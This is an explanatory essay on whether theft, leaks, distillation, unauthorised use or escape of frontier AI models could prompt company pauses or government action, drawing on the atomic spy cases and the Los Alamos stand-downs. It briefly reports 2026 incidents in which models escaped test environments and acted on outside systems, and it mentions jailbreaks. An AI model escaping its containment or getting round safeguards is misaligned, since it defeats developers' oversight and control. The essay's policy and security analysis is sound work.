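# Whether a Security Incident at a Frontier AI Company Could Trigger a Pause or a National Response

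## What counts as a security incident, a pause and a national response

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build these models and can lose control of them. The term *security incident* covers the theft, leak, copying or unauthorised use of a model or its data. It also covers the less familiar case of a model acting outside the limits its developer set.

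Whether a security incident would lead a government to halt AI development, regulate it faster, or do neither depends a good deal on what counts as an incident, a pause and a national response. A company that stops its own experiments for a week has paused, even if no government has acted and its competitors carry on. A national response is action by a central government because of the incident, so prosecuting a thief counts even if nobody stops training models. The kind of incident matters too, because a burglary at a laboratory calls for better physical security, while a model that gets out of its test environment gives people reason to doubt the laboratory's work and seems, on its face, more likely to stop it.

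### What a thief would have

A trained model consists mostly of its *weights*, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the weights most need protection because they are the product of the expensive data, algorithms and computing power that go into a model. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

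A thief avoids that cost, but needs computing power and the model's architecture to use the stolen copy. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than a word). The architecture is the layout that the weights fit into. Many employees know it, and an engineer could memorize it and leave the building. Otherwise, the thief might infer it from the weights.

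Ordinary customers reach a model through the company's computers, so the company can log what they ask, refuse some requests, close an account or withdraw the model. Once somebody else holds the weights, the company loses all of that control, and the new holder can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

The company also cannot get the weights back in any useful sense, because police who seize a drive full of them cannot show that it held the last copy. By 2024 RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model had leaked irreversibly. The two were a language model from Meta, in March 2023, and one from the French company Mistral, in January 2024.

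A halt at the victim company therefore does nothing about the stolen copy. It could only protect the next model, which is a weaker but still valid reason to halt. Several companies have published policies that set safety requirements, including security requirements, according to a model's capabilities. A theft might show that a company falls short of its own security requirements, which would give it a reason to halt until it meets them.

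RAND drew on the literature and interviews with 32 experts to list 38 ways of stealing a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. One tool on the market, a USB cable that gives full remote control of a computer, cost $180. RAND also defined five security levels. A company at level 1 can keep out amateurs, one at level 3 can keep out criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and one at level 5 could withstand a state that had made it a priority target. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the frontier companies at about level 3. Lisa Thiergart, in a talk titled *Security*, placed most of them slightly lower, between levels 2 and 3. Both are outsiders' estimates, because the companies do not publish their security levels.

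Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. This matters more here than the levels do, because a theft that nobody detects cannot trigger any response, and one that only intelligence agencies know about can trigger only a quiet one.

### Five kinds of incident

- Stolen weights. An outsider or insider takes the model itself, and whoever receives a copy can run and alter it. The Meta leak of 2023 is the standard example.

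- Leaked training data or methods. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Know-how of this sort is spread across many people and documents. For that reason Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, judge it harder to protect than weights, and their RAND study lists 44 ways of attacking it. On the other hand, a stolen method is not yet a model. The thief still has to pay for the training.

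- Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A rival might send a model a huge number of questions through ordinary paid accounts and train its own system on the answers. It would copy abilities without ever touching the weights. RAND counts this among its 38 attacks, though in 2024 its experts agreed that they were very unsure how feasible such AI-specific attacks were.

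- Unauthorised use. In April 2026 a group without permission reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access that a contractor held, on the day the company began a limited release. The company can end this kind of incident itself by closing the access. A *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, is a close relative: the user may have every right to be there, but not to get that answer.

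- Escape. A developer tests a model inside a closed computer environment, and the model finds a way out and acts on systems beyond it. The escapes of 2026, and the pauses that companies imposed on themselves, belong here.

In the first four cases a person takes something, and the danger is what that person does next. In an escape there may be no adversary, so there is nobody to prosecute or sanction, and the danger comes from the developer's own work.

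### Degrees of stopping

A *pause* is a temporary stop to training or developing frontier models. Newspapers and politicians also use the word for many other things, so a defined scale is useful.

| Response | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Everything |
| Company pause | Some or all of one developer's work, by its own decision | Work at every other company |
| Access suspension | Use of a model, by some or all of its users | Development of that model and its successors |
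| Halt to one class of work | One kind of training or experiment, wherever the order applies | All other development |
| General halt | Training and development of frontier models across at least one country | Use of existing models, unless the order covers that too |

These categories are ordered roughly by breadth. An access suspension may cost a company far more money than a voluntary pause, yet leave every training run going. This difference between stopping use and stopping development is important in the case of the 2026 order against two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

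A halt can last for years and still be a pause. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan shut down all its reactors and later reopened some of them, while Germany decided to close its own permanently (AI Impacts, *Examples of Warning Signs*, 2023). In the first years after the accident, an observer could have mistaken Japan's long pause for a permanent shutdown.

Many responses don't stop any work, so the table omits them. A government can impose secrecy rules, require companies to report incidents, prosecute the thief, name a foreign state as the culprit, or spend money on defences. Some of these are *binding acts*, measures that the people addressed must obey, unlike a statement or a voluntary agreement. But a binding act doesn't necessarily halt work, and much of the confusion about whether governments "acted" after an incident comes from failing to distinguish measures that bind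 from measures that halt work.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed that American developers write a "national security case" before they release a frontier model. The case would be a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would be an incident. Ortega modelled this definition on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, and it includes *near-misses*, which are events that could have caused great harm but caused little or none. The developer would have 24 hours from discovering an incident to report it to a government agency, which could coordinate emergency containment, investigate, and require security improvements from every relevant company.

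Most of that would let development continue. It would make someone with authority more likely to hear about an incident in time, which has some value given how many attacks stay secret. However, Ortega limited the proposal to publicly released models, so as written it would not cover the theft of an unreleased model or an escape during internal testing.

### Why some events lead to laws and most do not

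Political scientists have studied how disasters affect policy for about forty years. Much of this work starts from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. Kingdon described three largely independent streams: problems that compete for officials' attention; proposals, which experts and officials develop whether or not anyone is asking for them; and politics, which includes elections, interest groups and the public mood. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, often briefly, in which the three can join. Joining them usually takes a *policy entrepreneur*, a person who has put time and money into a proposal and can present it as the answer to a pressing problem.

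On this account, an incident supplies only the problem. If no workable proposal is ready, or the politics are hostile, the window closes without a new policy. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the strongest proposals as thoroughly worked out, technically viable and easy to implement, which would seem to favour modest measures. A reporting duty with precedents in three other industries is easier to pass quickly than a general halt, which needs somebody to define what must stop, check that it has stopped, and decide when it may start again.

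Kingdon wrote that problems often need "a little push", and called a crisis or disaster that provides it a *focusing event*. Thomas Birkland later made the idea precise enough to test. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a definable place or community, or reveals that one could be harmed in the future. Under this definition, policymakers and the public also learn of the event at virtually the same time. Birkland added the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw.

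The theft of a model's weights fits that definition awkwardly. It may reveal possible future harm, which is enough to meet that part of the definition. But the company may not notice the theft until months later, officials may know long before the public does, and there is no visible damage. The victims, if there are any, could be anywhere. An escape that a company discloses promptly fits better, although it too may leave no visible damage.

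*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and visibility mattered a lot in these cases. The Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989 caused very visible damage and ended fourteen years of deadlock in the US Congress over oil spill legislation. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had effects people could not see, led to less concrete results in a field where opinion was already polarised.

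Focusing events generally change agendas more reliably than they change laws. Most disasters bring more press and official attention, but fewer lead a government to explore possible responses, and fewer still end in a new policy. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings in the United States, which draw attention but seldom change the law, partly because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. Research they cite also suggests that policy windows tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates, rather than after a single event. When a law does pass, it may only add money to existing programmes.

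A more recent review, *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change* (Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti, 2026), examined 86 studies and found changes in policy output in 85% of them. This does not mean that a crisis has an 85% chance of changing policy, because the review covered only studies that explicitly discussed a link between crisis and change. Crises that had no effect were therefore unlikely to be included. The review describes crisis-driven change as "neither uniform nor inevitable".

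The size of the harm does not determine the policy response either. The cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, hurt nobody, yet AI Impacts lists it among the events behind Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops. The same list includes the hypothesis that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The pandemic killed millions, but by the end of 2023 the hypothesis had led only to some efforts to ban risky virus research and no significant change in policy. AI Impacts warns that it researched some entries more thoroughly than others, and the causal link in both cases is loose. Still, these cases give reason to be cautious about the common but disputed assumption that a bad enough AI incident would act as a *warning shot*, alerting people to a larger danger while leaving time to act.

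A fast response can also be misleading. Birkland observed in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (2013) that governments often legislate after a disaster before they have learned anything from it. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act right after the attacks of September 11, 2001, without real analysis, and created the Department of Homeland Security two days before it created the commission to investigate the attacks. People also use disasters to advance goals they already had. After an AI theft, advocates of secrecy, of tougher policy towards China and of a pause would probably each present the theft as proof that they had been right.

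### Six questions for every case

Cases from nuclear weapons, biology, computing and AI differ so much that comparison needs a fixed set of questions.

1. What did the company, laboratory or agency lose? A design, a pathogen, a hacking tool and a set of weights differ in how far the loss can be undone.
2. By whose act? A spy, a careless employee, a foreign state and the technology itself call for different remedies.
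3. What harm could people see at the time? Harm that emerged years later cannot explain what officials did in the first month.
4. How many days passed before the first binding act? The count starts when the authorities learned of the incident, or, where the record does not show that, when it became public. Speeches and voluntary pledges do not end it.
5. What did that act stop? The answer is a place on the scale above, and quite often it is "nothing".
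6. How long did the stop last, and did work resume because somebody had fixed the fault, or because a deadline or the public's interest had run out?

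## The atomic spies, 1945 to 1950

Twice in the five years after the Second World War, the United States government learned that spies had passed secrets of its atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union. The spies took mostly knowledge, so these cases are fairly similar to the theft of a model's weights, where the owner keeps the original but cannot get the copy back. Neither discovery slowed American weapons work. In 1946, news of a spy ring in Canada helped turn a bill about civilian control of atomic energy into a strict secrecy law. The exposure of the physicist Klaus Fuchs in 1950 probably contributed to a secret order, issued less than six weeks later, that sped up work on the hydrogen bomb. Popular histories also credit his exposure with the decision to build the bomb, but the dates count against this.

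### Gouzenko and the Atomic Energy Act

On the night of 5 September 1945, Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, fled with more than a hundred documents that exposed a large spy ring. Only one of its members had atomic secrets to give, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the staff of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. He was Allan Nunn May, a British physicist on the wartime Anglo-Canadian atomic project. May had given a Soviet officer samples of two kinds of uranium and later confessed to writing a general report on what he knew.

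The governments concerned kept the affair quiet for five months. In February 1946 it reached the press through a leak that British officials appear to have arranged, and on 15 February Canadian police began detaining suspects. Wellerstein's *liminal 1946* (2013) recounts that Congress was finishing its hearings that month on Senator Brien McMahon's bill to put atomic energy under a civilian commission.

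The section of McMahon's original bill on the dissemination of information let scientists publish basic research freely and relied on the existing Espionage Act to protect other information. Newspaper stories collected in *Canada espionage case (2-15-46)* reported that officials were now saying the Espionage Act could not check the flow of information. Some committee members and scientists were still asking for fewer internal barriers between researchers.

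The finished law had a section on the *control* of information instead. It created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. This data was secret from the start, without an official having to stamp it, and stayed secret until the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. A person who passed on restricted data to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or death if a jury recommended it. The law also transferred responsibility for investigating the project's staff from the army to the FBI.

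The Senate approved the bill on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July, and President Harry Truman signed it on 1 August. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the outcome as a victory for supporters of civilian control over supporters of the military, and the conflict between these groups was the main one at the time.

It is harder to say how much of the secrecy was due to Gouzenko. The wartime project had worked under rigid controls, which the Act largely continued. A rival army-backed bill that had hearings in October 1945 was already strict about secrecy, months before the public had heard of any spy ring. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows quite well. The news from Canada provided a reason to adopt rules that the army had wanted all along, and it probably changed the content of McMahon's bill more than its chances of passing.

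The Act also ended nuclear cooperation with Britain and Canada. The encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes the resulting rift. Both countries had contributed scientists and technology, and the rules on restricted data now barred them from receiving anything. Most of Congress did not know about the secret wartime agreement that had promised Britain a partnership, so some members may not have realised that they were breaking it. The cutoff was therefore not necessarily a punishment for May.

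Weapons work continued throughout. In July 1946, while Congress was still working on the bill, the American military exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

### What Fuchs gave away

A notebook among the Canadian papers contained the name Fuchs, a clue to a much worse leak. Nobody made the connection for years, as Time magazine's *Worse Than Murder* recounted after his arrest.

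Klaus Fuchs was a German refugee and a communist who had become a British citizen. He came to the United States with Britain's wartime scientific mission, and the American army accepted a British assurance that he could be trusted. In 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating the uranium needed for bombs. He then spent almost two years at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons. He gave Soviet agents detailed written data on both gaseous diffusion and weapons design, and he kept spying after he returned to Britain to run theoretical physics at its main atomic laboratory.

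Fuchs was able to return to the United States in 1947 despite the new secrecy law. In a note of 3 February 1950 (Truman Library, 1950), Secretary of State Dean Acheson wrote that a colleague had just told him Fuchs had come for conferences at the Atomic Energy Commission. According to the colleague, the Commission had admitted Fuchs on the basis of some letters and had not informed the FBI.

Estimates of the time Fuchs saved the Soviet Union varied widely. The Joint Committee's staff estimated that four people together had saved it 18 months or more: Fuchs, May, an American machinist named David Greenglass, and Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who fled east in 1950 and whom nobody had proved to be a spy. A chemist who had worked with Fuchs told reporters that Fuchs alone could have advanced the Soviet timetable by a year. William Laurence, the science writer of the *New York Times*, estimated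 at least three years and possibly ten. None of them had seen Soviet records, so these were informed guesses at best.

The hydrogen bomb needs a separate estimate. In April 1946 Fuchs had attended a secret conference at Los Alamos on the hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". The design was essentially a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, which an atomic bomb would ignite at one end. Calculations in 1950 showed that igniting it would take enormous quantities of tritium, a rare and expensive form of hydrogen, and that the burning fuel would then lose heat faster than it produced it. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the design that worked in early 1951, which relied on strongly compressing the fuel first.

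Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, argued that the hydrogen bomb secrets Fuchs knew were "worse than worthless". Their main evidence was a once top-secret 1952 history by Hans Bethe, the wartime head of theoretical physics at Los Alamos, who concluded that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information must have failed. Their argument may go slightly too far, because they wrote before the Russian archives opened, and documents from those archives show that Fuchs passed on further hydrogen bomb material in 1948. But their point about the 1946 design stands, so Washington was soon to react to a loss it had badly overestimated.

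### Why the case for restraint lost

The argument over the Super was months old when Fuchs confessed. It began with the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, which ended the American monopoly years earlier than many people had expected. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, concluded that the United States should build the Super on a "crash" basis, as Time's *A Matter of Energy* describes.

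The Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), which met under J. Robert Oppenheimer on 29 and 30 October. All eight members present opposed the bomb, but they disagreed about what the United States should do if the Soviet Union built one. Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, would still have opposed it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but Fermi reluctantly accepted that the United States would have to match a Soviet one.

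The advisers had practical objections too. The reactors that made a kilogram of tritium could have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium instead, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Lee DuBridge, another adviser, calculated that thirty ordinary atomic bombs could be as effective as the Super against any realistic target. Three of the five commissioners also opposed going ahead, and they set out their positions in a memorandum that Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, sent to Truman (Lilienthal 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*).

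*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) places the high point of this opposition in December 1949. The opposition had collapsed by the end of January 1950, and the paper gives several reasons, none of which involves a spy.

The opponents of the hydrogen bomb never persuaded Acheson, whom Truman trusted. After hearing Oppenheimer out, Acheson asked a colleague how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. On 13 January 1950, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and Truman thought their paper made a lot of sense. Two of the three Atomic Energy Commission members who had opposed the bomb began to waver.

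Secrecy did further damage. After Senator Edwin Johnson accidentally mentioned the Super on television in November, Truman forbade officials and scientific advisers to discuss it in public. The General Advisory Committee had to keep quiet, while two prominent scientists outside the government, who were not bound by the order, campaigned for the bomb. Even insiders lacked basic facts. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner and an opponent of the Super, never knew how many atomic bombs his country had.

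Truman had referred the question to Acheson, Lilienthal and the Secretary of Defense, Louis Johnson. They brought him their recommendation on 31 January, in a meeting that took seven minutes. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history, recounts that Lilienthal tried to explain his doubts, but Truman interrupted to say that a quiet examination would have been possible if Senator Johnson had not made his unfortunate statement. Now, Truman said, there was so much excitement that he had no choice. If a leak hurried Truman's decision, it was apparently the senator's statement, which was made on television.

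The January order was also more limited than its reputation suggests. In his letter to Lilienthal, in the *Papers of Harry S Truman, President's Secretary's Files*, Truman told the Commission to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was technically feasible, and left the scale and pace of the work to the Commission and the Defense Department. He had accepted a recommendation, quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, that treated the choices after a successful test as more fundamental and still open. He said publicly that the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for the international control of atomic energy.

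### Did Truman know about Fuchs?

Fuchs first confessed on 24 January, according to Today in History's *Klaus Fuchs Convicted*, and signed a written statement three days later. The rest of the timetable below comes mostly from Galison and Bernstein and from Hewlett and Duncan.

| Date, 1950 | The Fuchs case | The hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January | Fuchs confesses to British intelligence | |
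| 27 January | He signs a confession at the War Office in London | Two commissioners signal that they may drop their opposition |
| 31 January | | Truman orders the feasibility work and announces it |
| 1 February | Truman learns of the espionage | |
| 2 February | The commissioners learn of it; British police arrest Fuchs | The Commission and the military begin arguing over scale and pace |
| 3 February | The news becomes public | |
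| 24 February | A Pentagon appraisal of the leak has reached the White House | Secretary Johnson asks for an "all-out program" |
| 1 March | A London court convicts Fuchs, who gets 14 years | |
| 10 March | The Joint Committee reads his full confession for the first time | Truman secretly orders preparations for production |

Some accounts conflict with the entry for 1 February. According to an Oxford University Press blog article, Truman learned of the confession just days before he decided. Time's *The H-Bomb Delay* described his three advisers tensely discussing Fuchs on 31 January itself. The physicist Herbert York made a similar claim in a history of the decision. If these accounts are right, fear of what Fuchs had given away could have influenced the decision.

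The evidence for the later date is much better. Galison and Bernstein rely on an FBI memorandum of 1 February. They found no record from the time that supports York, and much that contradicts him. On 2 February, when Strauss told him about Fuchs, Lilienthal wrote in his diary that "the roof fell in today". It would be odd to write that about news he had discussed two days earlier. Time also reported that Lilienthal voted against the bomb, but he reluctantly joined a unanimous recommendation. In the State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*, a list of its published papers for 1950, the document filed under Fuchs's name is dated 13 February. This is weaker evidence, because editors choose what to print.

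Even if Truman did hear something early, it might not have mattered much. He had wanted to build the bomb since at least November, and Galison and Bernstein call his decision "virtually inevitable". The Soviet test, the Joint Chiefs and Congress are enough to explain the decision.

### The March order

The case that Fuchs's spying influenced the order of 10 March is stronger. According to Hewlett and Duncan, Robert LeBaron, who chaired the committee that linked the military to the Commission, asked two generals to assess what Fuchs had known. They reported that his knowledge could significantly increase Soviet capabilities. LeBaron warned Secretary Johnson that the Soviet Union might be much closer to a hydrogen bomb than anyone had believed. Johnson sent the appraisal to the White House and, with the support of the Joint Chiefs, asked for an all-out programme. Truman gave the order two weeks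 later, telling the Commission to prepare for production without waiting to learn whether the weapon would work.

This is unusually direct evidence that a leak influenced a decision, even though Hewlett and Duncan's book is an official history that the Commission's officials could amend. Hirsch and Mathews leave open whether Fuchs affected the January decision, but they have no doubt that he affected this one.

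Other pressures also mattered, and Galison and Bernstein give them more weight than Fuchs. One was a bleak new military assessment of how much atomic bombing could achieve. The people who cited Fuchs had wanted a faster programme before they heard of him. Strauss, who had been pressing for the bomb since the autumn, told the FBI's director on 2 February that the case would strengthen Truman's hand and make other physicists careful about what they said in public. Birkland described the same opportunism after disasters. Strauss later hoped that parts of the confession would persuade Bethe, but Bethe held out until the Korean War, which began in June. The war would very likely have produced something like the March order anyway, so Fuchs may have brought it forward by only a few months.

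Some people read the evidence correctly. Oppenheimer told officials on 27 February that if the Soviet Union had made any advances using what Fuchs gave it, "they were marvelous indeed". Meanwhile, the public moved towards restraint. At the end of January, Americans were almost evenly divided on whether to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union before going ahead. By March, 68 per cent wanted to try for international control first and 23 per cent did not, though most expected the attempt to fail. Because the order was secret, there was no public debate in which these views could have counted.

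It is also unclear how much time the order gained. Within months, calculations showed that the design Truman was rushing into production would not work. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb in November 1952, after a breakthrough that Bethe attributed partly to "a series of accidents".

### The six questions

| | Gouzenko's disclosures | Fuchs |
|---|---|---|
| What was lost | Uranium samples and a general account of the project | Detailed data on bomb design and uranium separation, and early ideas for the hydrogen bomb |
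| By whose act | A British physicist working for the Soviet Union | Another British physicist working for the Soviet Union |
| Harm people could see | None | The Soviet test of 1949, which many now blamed on him |
| Days to the first binding act | About 160, to the arrests in Canada; 330 to the Atomic Energy Act | 9, from confession to arrest; 45 to the March order |
| What it stopped | Nuclear cooperation with Britain and Canada, but no weapons work | Nothing; the March order speeded the work |
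| For how long | About 12 years | No stop |

The nine-day figure makes the authorities look faster than they were. American investigators had given Britain a lead in 1949, so the delay was months if measured from the first suspicion. In the Canadian case, most of the delay before the arrests was deliberate, because the governments were deciding what to do with a secret that embarrassed an ally.

The halt to cooperation with Britain is the only real stop in either case, and the Fuchs case helped to prolong it. In July 1949 Truman met congressional leaders to discuss giving Britain and Canada a larger share in the programme. Members of the Joint Committee soon attacked the idea in public, according to Fleming's *The Cold War & Its Origins, 1917–1960*. Three days after the news of Fuchs broke, *Official U.S. Discussions* (1950), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, reported that some congressmen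 expected the case to stiffen the opposition. Full cooperation on weapons returned only in 1958. By then Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb, so the United States had much less to protect by refusing.

American officials halted weapons work at Los Alamos after data losses in 1999 and 2004, but a halt had no obvious appeal in 1950. The Soviet Union already had the secrets, and a pause would have given it more time to use them. Whether a theft of model weights would similarly speed up a race depends partly on whether the government sees the thief as a rival like the Soviet Union.

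## Security stand-downs at Los Alamos, 1999 and 2004

Los Alamos, where Fuchs spied in the 1940s, is one of the three laboratories responsible for America's nuclear weapons. Officials have halted work there several times over lost or exposed data, most notably in 1999 and 2004. In April 1999 the Energy Secretary suspended classified computing at all three laboratories for two weeks. In July 2004 the director of Los Alamos stopped nearly all work there, partly because two computer disks were believed missing. The disks had never existed, but the last activities took more than ten months to return to normal.

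Officials called each halt a *stand-down*. Staff stop their normal work, look for faults, and correct the worst of them before starting again.

### The Cox Report and Wen Ho Lee

The Congressional Research Service's *China* traces the 1999 affair to 1995, when an informant gave the CIA a secret Chinese document with design information on the W88, the most advanced American warhead. Chinese intelligence had apparently directed the informant, for reasons nobody established. The FBI opened an investigation that September, and the press first reported the story in January 1999.

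In May, a House committee under Representative Chris Cox published its findings. Its *Cox Report Overview* stated that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons and that what China now had was "on a par with our own". Representative Spratt, who sat on the committee, called that conclusion "a reach", according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999). The American Intelligence Community had been more cautious in April. It judged that espionage had probably sped up China's work on future weapons, but it could not tell whether China had any blueprints, and it saw no new weapons deployed. A presidential panel under former Senator Warren Rudman considered the Intelligence Community's assessment the most accurate.

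Investigators had meanwhile settled on one suspect, Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos who worked on computer codes that simulate nuclear explosions. On 5 March 1999 FBI agents searched his office and found that he had copied weapons codes from the classified network to an unclassified one. Los Alamos fired him three days later. The copying was a security breach, but nobody ever connected it to the W88 document. By November the FBI reportedly had evidence, based on errors in the document, that the leak came from one of the organisations that assemble the finished weapons.

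In December the Justice Department charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets, though not with espionage. He spent nine months in jail, at first in solitary confinement. During that time the case weakened, as a weapons expert testified that 99 per cent of the downloaded information was already public and an FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count and was released. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000) records Judge James Parker apologising to him and saying that the executive branch had led the court astray.

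FBI Director Louis Freeh still defended the prosecution. In a *Statement for the Record*, he pointed out that the downloading had taken nearly 40 hours over 70 days, which does not look like carelessness. Lee maintained that he had made the tapes as backups and thrown them away. FBI agents later searched a landfill for them and reportedly found nothing.

### Two weeks without classified computers, and a new agency

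Energy Secretary Bill Richardson ordered the computer stand-down on 2 April 1999, four weeks after the search of Lee's office. In the meantime, according to *Statement by Secretary of Energy Bill Richardson* (Richardson, 1999), the laboratories blocked transfers from classified to unclassified machines within a work area, put tamper-proof seals over hard drives, and began requiring two people to authorise moving unclassified files off classified computers.

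The halt could not recover anything Lee had copied, but it closed the route he had used. The improvement was uneven. In September Los Alamos received a "satisfactory" security rating, while the other two laboratories, Livermore and Sandia, were rated "marginal", a drop for Sandia, which had been satisfactory before the stand-down.

Congress wanted a more lasting change. In May three senators, including Pete Domenici of New Mexico, where Los Alamos is located, drafted a plan to put the laboratories under a new agency inside the Energy Department. Senate leaders dropped the plan after Richardson threatened to recommend a veto. In June Rudman's panel called the department a "dysfunctional bureaucracy" that could not reform itself, and also recommended a separate agency. Richardson accepted the idea in July, provided that he kept control of the agency, and the Senate approved a version 96 to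 1. President Bill Clinton signed the law creating the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on 5 October 1999, and the agency opened the following March.

The law came about nine months after the first press reports but four years after the government learned of the leak, so publicity seems to have mattered more than the discovery. In those four years officials issued several security orders, which the department was slow to carry out. A presidential directive of February 1998 took more than a year to reach the laboratories as a working plan.

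The law also barred visitors from certain countries until intelligence and FBI officials certified the security measures. Richardson could waive the ban case by case, and within two months he said he would start granting waivers.

The losses continued under the new agency. In May 2000, as a wildfire threatened Los Alamos, staff went to move two hard drives to a fireproof vault and found them missing. Route Fifty's *Top officials promise to solve mystery of disappearing, reappearing drives* (2000) describes senators attacking Richardson's record after the drives turned up.

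### July 2004

On 7 July 2004 staff at Los Alamos reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. The fullest account of what followed is *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. Laboratory officials told the auditors that in both cases employees had disregarded procedures and then tried to cover up what happened.

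The director, G. Peter Nanos, stopped all work with removable classified media on 15 July, and nearly all other work the next day. Kestenbaum (2004), in *Los Alamos National Laboratory is missing sensitive material*, reported that the order applied to some 4,000 to 5,000 scientists and technicians. On 23 July the Energy Department told all its sites to stop using such media until they had counted and secured what they held. Almost all the sites resumed within six weeks.

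Earlier losses had drawn much smaller responses. When Los Alamos lost track of ten disks in December 2003, the University of California, which ran the laboratory under contract, halted only some computer operations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*. Officials said the July 2004 case was different because of the attempted cover-up. The laboratory's reportable safety, security and environmental incidents had also risen, from 81 in fiscal year 2002 to 98 in the year to June 2004. The manager of the NNSA's local office had already discussed a series of smaller stand-downs with the laboratory. The missing disks were therefore one of several reasons for the July halt, and perhaps not the main one.

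Managers sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities and restarted them by risk.

| Risk | Activities | Who approved the restart | When almost all resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, such as office work and unclassified computing | 341 | An associate director of the laboratory | By mid-August 2004 |
| Moderate, such as light laboratory work | 25 | The director and the NNSA's local manager | Late August to November 2004 |
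| High, such as work with nuclear materials or classified disks | 18 | The director and the NNSA's local manager, after an additional independent review; work with classified disks also needed the Deputy Secretary of Energy's approval | October 2004 to February 2005 |

Staff found more than 3,400 problems and had to fix 430 of them before restarting work. Some critical work continued throughout the stand-down under special NNSA oversight. An employee stayed in Greece to calibrate radiation detectors before the Athens Olympics, and the laboratory shipped a nuclear fuel assembly to France because holding it back might have cost $1 billion. A few of these activities, including explosive tests, did not return to normal rules until May 2005.

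Kestenbaum's *Classified Los Alamos Data May Not Be Missing* (2004) reported that by 11 August 2004 investigators suspected no disks were missing. An Energy Department memorandum of 21 January 2005 confirmed this, according to Mason's *‘Missing’ top-secret Los Alamos disks never existed*. Somebody had entered bar codes for disks that staff planned but never made. SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* adds that two employees had signed an inventory sheet without taking an inventory. The laboratory fired them and said that without the false sheet it might have solved the mystery quickly.

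The doubts raised in August did not end the stand-down. Most low-risk work had already resumed by then, but dangerous work remained suspended for months, presumably because the safety review alone had become enough reason to continue the suspension.

### What the stand-down cost

Los Alamos estimated the cost at $121 million, and the NNSA gave $370 million as an upper limit. The laboratory cost about $2 billion a year to run.

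The estimates differed so much partly because they counted the cost of partially idle units differently. GAO gave the example of a hypothetical unit whose staff cost $10,000 a day and spent 40 per cent of their time on low-risk work, 50 per cent on moderate-risk work and 10 per cent on high-risk work. Once everything except the high-risk work had resumed, the laboratory would count $1,000 a day as the cost of the stand-down, while the NNSA would count the full $10,000 until the last activity restarted. The NNSA also included much more overhead. Adding the support costs the laboratory left out would have raised its figure to about $155 million.

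GAO concluded that nobody could calculate the true cost, because the laboratory had not recorded how people spent their time. Some scientists wrote papers or worked through a backlog while they waited. On the other hand, neither estimate included the cost of fixing the 3,047 problems that the laboratory had put off until after the restart.

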